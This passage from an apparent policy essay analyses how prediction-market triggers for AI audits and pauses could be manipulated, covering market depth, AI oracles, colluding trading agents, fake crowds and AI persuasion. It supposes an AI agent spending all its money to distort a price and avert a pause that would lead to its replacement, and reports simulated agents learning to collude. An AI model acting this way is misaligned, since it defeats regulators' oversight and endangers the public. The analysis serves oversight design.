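Disagreement between sources is an unreliable warning on its own. *ACon²* points out that measures of spread are easier to manipulate than a median, so someone could distort a few sources to create false alarms and stop a service from working. If an oversight trigger switched itself off whenever its sources disagreed, a developer could distort a few of them to prevent an alarm. Having people review the disagreement would be safer.

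### Paying for depth

A sponsor can make a price harder to move by putting money into the market. Suppose a sponsor puts $10 million into a constant-product pool for the accident contract, which trades at its true value of 30 cents. Ignoring fees, someone who pushes the price down to 20 cents needs about $5.2 million of capital and can expect to lose about $365,000. If other traders push the price back up, the manipulator has to pay again to lower it.

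The sponsor's losses may be much larger. As the outcome becomes clear, traders buy the winning contracts from the pool and leave it with the losing ones. If the sponsor keeps the money in until the price is close to zero or $1, it will lose nearly all of the $10 million, apart from any fees the pool has earned. Withdrawing earlier would save money but remove the protection. A cost of $365,000 per push is unlikely to deter a developer that would lose hundreds of millions of dollars in a pause, unless other traders respond quickly and often.

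Depth also depends on who can trade. In markets like MetaDAO's, people generally need to hold the organisation's token to bet against a proposal. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* returns to the proposer who wants $1 million for unnecessary consulting. The proposer pays 4 cents too much for each pass token, so others must sell 25 million of them before the scheme loses money, and many holders may not want to sell. Letting outsiders bet against the proposal would bring in more money, but they would risk losing if the proposer knew something they didn't.

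A regulator could also require a minimum market depth before the trigger acts, which would prevent false alarms that are cheap to cause. If a market suddenly became thin, officials should review it so that the rule doesn't suppress real alarms.

### Position limits need to know who is trading

A limit on how much one person can bet reduces what they can win by moving the outcome. Dai and colleagues suggest such a limit for contracts like Polymarket's. They also suggest settling the contracts at a random moment and taxing trades in the underlying asset just before settlement. Nobody has yet tested any of these measures on the Bitcoin contract.

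An exchange can apply the limit to each person only if it knows who they are. One person can open many crypto wallets, so a limit of $1,000 per wallet would inconvenience a well-funded trader more than stop them. Identity checks solve part of this problem, but they exclude people who want to remain anonymous, perhaps including employees who know about a danger at their own company. They also don't stop a group of real people from acting together, as the members of a Berlin party were asked to do in 1999.

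A tight limit on how much each trader can bet also restricts the traders who correct a price, so it works best when many people know something and each can bet a little. If only three people understand a developer's safety problems, a limit of a few thousand dollars each might be too low for them to outbid a crowd of uninformed traders.

Nor does any limit on bets reduce what a developer would gain by avoiding an inspection.

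### Surveillance and fines work slowly

The currency case is the best evidence that investigations can change behaviour. Evans and colleagues found that the banks later fined for rigging reduced their total trading by a fifth over the study period, and that trading during the fix became cheaper after the scandal broke in 2013. Price reversals also fell before the window changed, which further suggests that the investigations had an effect.

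But the traders had carried on for almost six years. The FCA complained that the banks had failed to fix the underlying problems even after earlier fines for manipulating Libor, a benchmark interest rate. Its investigation took 13 months and more than 70 enforcement staff, even though the banks were large, regulated and willing to settle. In the Mango Markets prosecution, the trader's identity was also openly known, but no conviction survived.

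Punishment can't undo a decision triggered a year earlier. Records of who traded are useful sooner, because an official could use them to check within hours whether most of the money behind an alarm came from one account, or from a company with a stake in the result. On an anonymous exchange, the official would see only a list of wallets.

### Can AI models judge what happened?

None of these measures protects the judgement of what happened in the world. Companies have started to use language models to make this judgement, partly because the models are cheap and have no bets of their own. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that UMA's system costs about half a cent per question and is right around 90% of the time.

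Kota tested whether several models would do better than one. Three fairly small or older models judged 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi, all using the same search results. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4%. When the models first read each other's reasoning and could change their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some models dropped correct answers after reading the reasoning of models that were confidently wrong.

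If each model were wrong 18% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. The actual vote did much worse because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Abaluck's plan to use several AI evaluators of different origins may have the same problem. However, forecasting a disaster is a different task from judging a past event, and today's best models are considerably stronger than the ones in the test.

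All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and these answers were right 97.9% of the time. Kota proposes settling such questions automatically and sending the rest to people. This would nearly halve the human work but leave about a dozen errors among the roughly 560 questions settled automatically.

The models' vote was right on only 58% of the test's 50 questions about companies, which are probably the closest to what an AI regulator would ask. The test also didn't include anyone trying to mislead the models. Since they all read the same evidence, one false report could fool all of them. In the dispute over the Iranian missile, a model would presumably have read Emanuel Fabian's article, so the people who threatened him would have had the same reason to threaten him.

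### Who checks the reviewers?

Having a person approve each action is the most flexible defence. A reviewer can ask why a price moved, notice a misleading contract, or reject a proposal that no averaging rule could catch. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* recommends that reviewers reject vague proposals before trading starts. When important details are missing, a sceptic may decline to bet against a proposal that looks bad, since the hidden part could be good. The paper also recommends rejecting contracts that let a proposer skip the promised work, and proposals backed by threats.

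The author acknowledges that reviewers could let their own bad proposals through and block everyone else's, so the market alone no longer controls the decision. Reviewers might also have a stake in the result, as the validators who overrode the price of JELLY did.

One reply, from a commenter on the post, is that the danger from unreviewed markets is mostly theoretical, in which case reviewers may do more harm than good. A stronger reply, at least for AI, is that a government already has officials with the power to inspect or pause a developer. Adding a market price doesn't give them new power, provided they have to explain themselves when they ignore an alarm. It may even make them easier to hold to account, because the public can see the price they ignored.

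The reviewers' powers can also be limited. A manipulator has less to gain if reviewers can delay an action for two days but not cancel it. But even a short delay might be too long when a model is about to be released.

### Rules that can only add scrutiny

The damage a manipulator can do depends on what the rule allows the price to change. Suppose every large AI developer has one audit a year, and a high price on its accident contract triggers an extra audit, while a low price changes nothing. A developer that holds the price down avoids the extra audit but still has the annual one. The public is no worse off than it would be without the market, as long as the annual audit is as thorough as before.

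Under a different rule, a low price also lets the developer skip its annual audit. The developer can then use the market to get less oversight than it would have had without the market. A rule that ends a pause when the price falls has the same weakness, because the developer loses money every day of the pause and so has a reason to push the price down. Abaluck's requirement that the forecast stay low for a fixed period makes this manipulation harder. If auditors decided when to end the pause, the decision would not depend on the price.

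A rule that only adds scrutiny still allows false alarms. A competitor could repeatedly trigger audits to slow a developer down or get it into the news. The regulator can limit the damage by keeping the first response small and capping the number of extra audits in a year. The extra scrutiny could also end on a fixed date unless officials renew it, which would stop it from building up indefinitely without letting a low price end it early.

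Combining several signals involves a similar choice. The table is for three hypothetical independent signals, each with a 5% chance of raising an alarm when there is no danger and a 20% chance of missing a real danger.

| Rule for acting | False alarm | Missed alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one signal fires | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| At least two fire | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| All three fire | 0.01% | 48.8% |

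It makes sense to order an extra audit when any one signal fires, because a false alarm takes a few weeks of staff time and missing a real problem might be a disaster. For a long pause, a regulator might require two signals. If one signal is enough, a competitor can cause a false alarm by distorting just one, while a developer who wants to prevent an alarm has to suppress every signal that would have fired. If all three are required, the developer has to suppress only one. Real signals will share some of their errors, as Kota's models did, so combining them will help less than the table suggests.

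A rule written so that it can only add scrutiny may still reduce it in practice. If the price of an accident contract stays at 2 cents for three years, a legislature looking for savings may decide that the annual audits are unnecessary. A developer that had kept the price low would then get less oversight, even though the rule was never triggered.

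## What AI agents change

Moving a price takes money and attention, and so does correcting one. AI agents, programs that can plan and act with little supervision, could supply more of both. Most of the evidence from real markets suggests that agents help correct prices, since they have made money by finding ones that were wrong. The evidence that agents might distort prices comes mainly from simulations. But AI companies could gain far more by escaping oversight than these agents have ever earned by correcting prices.

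### Whose goal the agent serves

In September 2026 the investing app Public began to let customers trade on the exchange Kalshi through AI agents. Grigera Naón (2026) explains in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that the customer describes a strategy and the AI turns it into fixed rules. The rules run as code once the customer approves them, and the agent can't trade outside them. The customer chooses the goal, so a regulator concerned about the trades has a person to question.

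A wealthy owner who wanted to distort a price could give an agent much more freedom than this. The manipulation might also be easier to keep secret, because fewer employees would have to know. The traders who rigged the currency fix had to cooperate across several banks, and investigators later read their messages. An agent's instructions and logs could provide similar evidence, but only after an investigator had found the owner.

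An agent pursuing its own ends would need to control money, and the means to hold and spend it already exist. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes x402, a payment system that the crypto company Coinbase launched in 2025. x402 lets a program pay in dollar tokens without having an account or needing a person to approve each payment.

No published case shows an AI agent manipulating a market with its own money for a purpose that nobody gave it. But companies have documented agents doing things that nobody wanted. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news reports, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its Claude models had given Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. These look more like mistakes than plans, and neither involved trading.

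An agent can also serve its owner's goal by a method the owner never chose. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman showed an early version of this in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023). Their simulated market included a trading program with outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark calculated from the market's trades. The program learned by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and repeating those that earned a reward. It learned to move the benchmark by trading at a loss, because its outside holdings gained more than the trades lost. The other traders followed simple rules, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the program would have done against capable opponents.

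### What trading agents have earned

Scott Alexander's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* includes a startup founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed both founders but said the second result could be luck. The figures rest on the founders' word, and people whose agents lost money have less reason to talk about it.

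The first founder said the AI could not do the same again, because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and similar agents were starting to compete for the rest. Another seven months at the same rate would have turned $2 million into more than $100 billion. *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) puts all trading on Kalshi and Polymarket in July 2026 at $53 billion.

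If the account is accurate, the agents' gains ran out because fewer large pricing errors were left to correct, which is good news for anyone who wants to rely on prices. A manipulator who created new errors would give these agents more chances to profit by correcting them, much as Robin Hanson predicted.

It is less clear how far this extends to AI safety. To grow that quickly, the money had to double about every two weeks, which is only possible with bets that pay out soon. An agent pursuing such growth would probably not trade even a badly mispriced five-year contract on a serious AI accident.

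### A gain with no useful upper limit

Two million dollars is very little to a large technology company. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the total capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the figure for five companies at up to $828 billion. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) gives the trading volume for one week in late September. The table rounds these amounts, and two from the earlier discussion of election markets, to the nearest power of ten.

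| Amount | Order of magnitude |
| --- | --- |
| Money needed to move a small congressional market by one cent | $10 |
| Money needed to move Kalshi's 2028 presidential market by one cent | $10,000 |
| One week of trading on prediction markets | $10 billion |
| Four technology companies' capital spending in 2026 | $1 trillion |

The weekly trading figure is the least useful for judging safety. Volume isn't depth, and Radde attributes most of the summer's growth to sports.

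Suppose an accident contract were as deep as the presidential market, and a developer wanted to hold its price ten cents too low. Pushing the price down that far would take about $100,000 each time. Assume that other traders restored the price every day and the developer lost the full $100,000 each time, a harsher outcome than any in the published record. Holding the price down for a year would then cost about $37 million. A pause that cost the developer even 1% of a $200 billion annual budget would cost $2 billion.

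This comparison is crude, because data centres would keep running existing models during a pause, but the gap is so wide that a better estimate probably wouldn't close it. Hanson could fairly reply that $37 million a year would attract many agents like the one on Kalshi, and that their money would make the price more expensive to hold down. That would raise the cost of an attack, perhaps by a lot, but it wouldn't limit the gain from one.

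A regulator can't cap that gain the way a lender can cap its loans. The gain includes the value of staying ahead of rivals, which the developer can estimate better than the regulator and has no reason to report honestly. The gain also grows with the industry, so a market that was deep enough one year might not be deep enough the next.

Other people could profit from a false alarm by trading on the developer's share price. Fears about AI spending helped cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, in October 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If a pause caused a fall one hundredth that size, the loss would still be $10 billion, roughly as much as people trade on prediction markets in a week.

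For an agent with its own goal, the gain from an attack might not be measurable in dollars. If a pause would lead to its replacement, and it valued money only as a way to prevent that, it might be willing to lose everything it had, so the cost of an attack would not deter it. The only financial barrier would be how much capital it could get, which in Smart and colleagues' model means its share of all the money in the market. Other traders would profit from betting against it only if they had enough money to outlast it.

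### Forecasts at eight dollars each

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that both people and machines enter. No AI had won it before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI was probably level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

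*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

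In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to competing with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, having written a year earlier that they couldn't. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts.

The price of a forecast may matter as much as its quality. Alexander paid another such company, FutureSearch, $8 for an estimate that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that a team of human superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. In the thin congressional markets, where $100 can move the price by five cents, a trader who reversed such a push could expect to earn only about $5, which wouldn't pay for an $8 forecast. Reversing a ten-cent push would earn about $20, which would pay for the forecast but fall far short of the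 cost of a human team.

Traders on Manifold often lacked an estimate that didn't come from the price. Cheap AI forecasts could also supply one. Alexander asked two AI forecasting services how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave a range of 5% to 10%. A regulator could ask for such an estimate whenever a price approaches a trigger, and investigate if it differs widely from the price.

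This works only if the AI doesn't take its estimate from the market. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market trackers "will move when the market moves". In its example about US interest rates, human superforecasters held steady and were right. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the mechanism is plausible. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, traders who give the market price full weight never push it back after someone moves it.

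Keeping the price away from an AI forecaster may be difficult. Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* (2026), a report by a company that sells online rumour monitoring, notes that search engines and language models index prediction market odds. News articles quote them too. An AI that reads 200 sources may therefore encounter the same manipulated price several times and treat each mention as separate evidence.

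### When many agents make the same mistake

A crowd of traders can be accurate even if each one is unreliable, because their errors partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on how similar the errors are. If σ is the typical size of one forecaster's error, n is the number of forecasters and c is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, then

typical error of the average = σ · √(c + (1 − c) / n)

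Suppose each forecaster is typically wrong by ten percentage points. With 100 forecasters whose errors are unrelated, the average forecast is typically wrong by only one point. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about seven points, and adding another 10,000 forecasters barely reduces that.

AI forecasters may well make correlated errors. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that they usually consist of a model such as ChatGPT or Claude with extra software to guide its research. Hundreds of trading agents could therefore depend on a handful of models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* makes the same point about markets in general. An older result holds that a well-designed market works even when its traders are naive, but it assumes that the traders make different mistakes.

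Wilson's data are weak evidence that a large number of agents doesn't guarantee a good price. A team of all 274 bots did far worse than the ten best, trailing the professionals by about 12 points per question. Weak bots may explain much of that gap without any shared errors, and they would gradually lose money in a real market.

Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. An OpenAI system did so in September. If agents underestimate the danger of a new model in the same way, the market price will already be too low, and the model's developer won't need to push it down.

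AI is also weak on "what would happen if" questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested it on these about a year before Alexander's article and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that it had probably improved but still trailed the best people. Abaluck's rule for ending a pause relies on an answer to one of these questions, how risky a model would be if work on it resumed.

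Agents that share a model may also share an interest in favoring the company that made it. A trader using Claude to price the risk of an accident at Anthropic would be relying on Anthropic's own product, as would a trader using ChatGPT to price the same risk at OpenAI. The model might be honest about its maker, but a regulator would want to test that before relying on such agents to correct the price. Abaluck's worry that evaluators might collude with the model they are judging also applies to these agents.

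### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Agents can also leave a price uncorrected because doing so is more profitable. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* summarises simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in which trading programs with private information about an asset learned through reinforcement learning to underreact to that information. This made the price less informative and earned the programs more than competing would have. The programs had no instructions to cooperate and did not communicate with each other.

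Dou and colleagues found two ways trading programs can come to collude. In the first, each program learns that if it trades more aggressively, the others will too, and everyone's profits will fall. This kind of collusion appears only when prices are not too efficient and the programs' information advantage is not too large. In the second, the programs share a bias in how they learn, so they all settle on the same cautious strategy, which can persist even in an efficient market.

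In Albert Kyle's model, which Hanson and Oprea extended, nine competing informed traders leave a tenth of the original uncertainty in the price. If they act as one, they leave half of it, and their combined profit is two-thirds higher. The informed newcomers whom Hanson expects a manipulator to attract would add little accuracy if they learned to act as one with the existing traders. An oversight trigger could then fail to go off even though several agents knew about the danger and none wanted to hide it.

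Market makers, the firms that post offers to buy and sell, may also hold back from competing on price. The 2024 paper *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* cites a simulation by Cont and Xiong in which rival market makers learned to keep the gap between their buying and selling prices wider than competition would allow. A wide gap, like a high fee, makes small distortions unprofitable to correct.

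How quickly programs learn to collude depends on how often they can act. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulates two sellers who repeatedly set prices. Their algorithms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations neither seller could gain by departing from it for a single round. Running 50,000 rounds takes about 14 hours at one round per second, but 137 years at one per day. Learning from scratch therefore looks much more feasible in a busy market than in a market on rare accidents, unless the programs practise in a simulation first.

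Agents built on language models may need less practice. Agrawal and colleagues (2025), cited in the same survey of market microstructure, ran simulated auctions in which such agents sold goods. The agents were more likely to collude when they could talk to each other, though some models colluded more than others. Telling the agents that someone was overseeing them also changed their behaviour.

These results may not carry over to real markets. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the earlier literature, points out that some findings disappear when the simulated market contains random noise. It also suggests that collusion may be harder to maintain among programs that explore more widely, in which case better learners would compete more. Real prediction markets are noisy, and anyone can join them. A newcomer that hasn't learned to hold back could profit from the pricing errors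 the others leave.

### False reports and fake crowds

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The post moved one of the deepest markets in the world, though the hackers bought and sold nothing. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes, briefly taking some $136 billion off the value of the S&P 500, and recovered just as quickly once people learned that the report was false.

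The fall was far too small to halt trading, and it ended so soon that a 30-minute average would hardly have moved. The report of an explosion at the White House was also easy to check. A false report of a safety failure inside an AI company could last much longer, because outsiders couldn't check it and many would discount the company's denial. If most trading agents relied on the same few models to read the news, they might also all treat the report as true at the same time.

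A trigger based directly on public opinion would be easier to manipulate than one based on a price. Faking public opinion was cheap even before modern AI. The New York attorney general's 2021 investigation of comments on net neutrality found that broadband companies had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old student on the other side of the debate used software to submit 7.7 million.

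Suppose a trigger fires when 20% of the posts about a developer express alarm. If 500 out of 10,000 genuine posts do, adding 1,875 fake alarmed posts would reach the threshold. At 50 cents each, these would cost about $940, whether or not the developer was dangerous. In a market, manipulators would expect to lose more money the further they pushed the price from the truth, and the traders who corrected the price would collect that money.

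Fakes tend to repeat the same text, and AI removes this remaining way, among others, to spot them. It also lets a single operator run accounts that hold conversations. In an experiment revealed in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,000 comments in a debating forum on Reddit without telling its members. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after an outcry over the lack of consent.

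Prediction markets can give people a reason to spread such material. Alethea counted about 1,500 posts between November 2025 and April 2026 falsely claiming that the food company Beyond Meat had filed for bankruptcy. The number of posts and the odds of bankruptcy on Polymarket both jumped in late March. The company published its quarterly results at about the same time, so both could have been reactions to real news, and Alethea doesn't claim that one caused the other.

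Over the same months, Alethea found about 1,600 posts claiming that Tim Cook was stepping down as head of Apple. Cook denied the rumours in March, and Apple announced his departure in April. A count of posts would have treated the true story and the false one almost identically.

### Changing minds is harder than adding voices

Some measures of opinion count only real people, for instance in a survey. A manipulator then has to persuade those people, and the evidence on how well AI can do that is mixed. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

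Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people. A chatbot argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without saying that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

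The two papers can be reconciled, because AI seems to persuade well in conversations openly about an issue but poorly when it slips an argument into conversations about something else. To shift a national survey by 15 points, a manipulator would need open conversations with a large part of the population, which would be hard to hide. Covert persuasion through a popular chatbot could reach many people, but a shift of one point in eight weeks would matter only if the survey were already close to the trigger.

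Replacing the people who answer a survey may be easier. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks that online surveys use to catch bots and careless answers, for about five cents per survey. A regulator that used a survey as a trigger would therefore have to verify that its respondents were human, and they would lose their anonymity, as traders do under identity checks.
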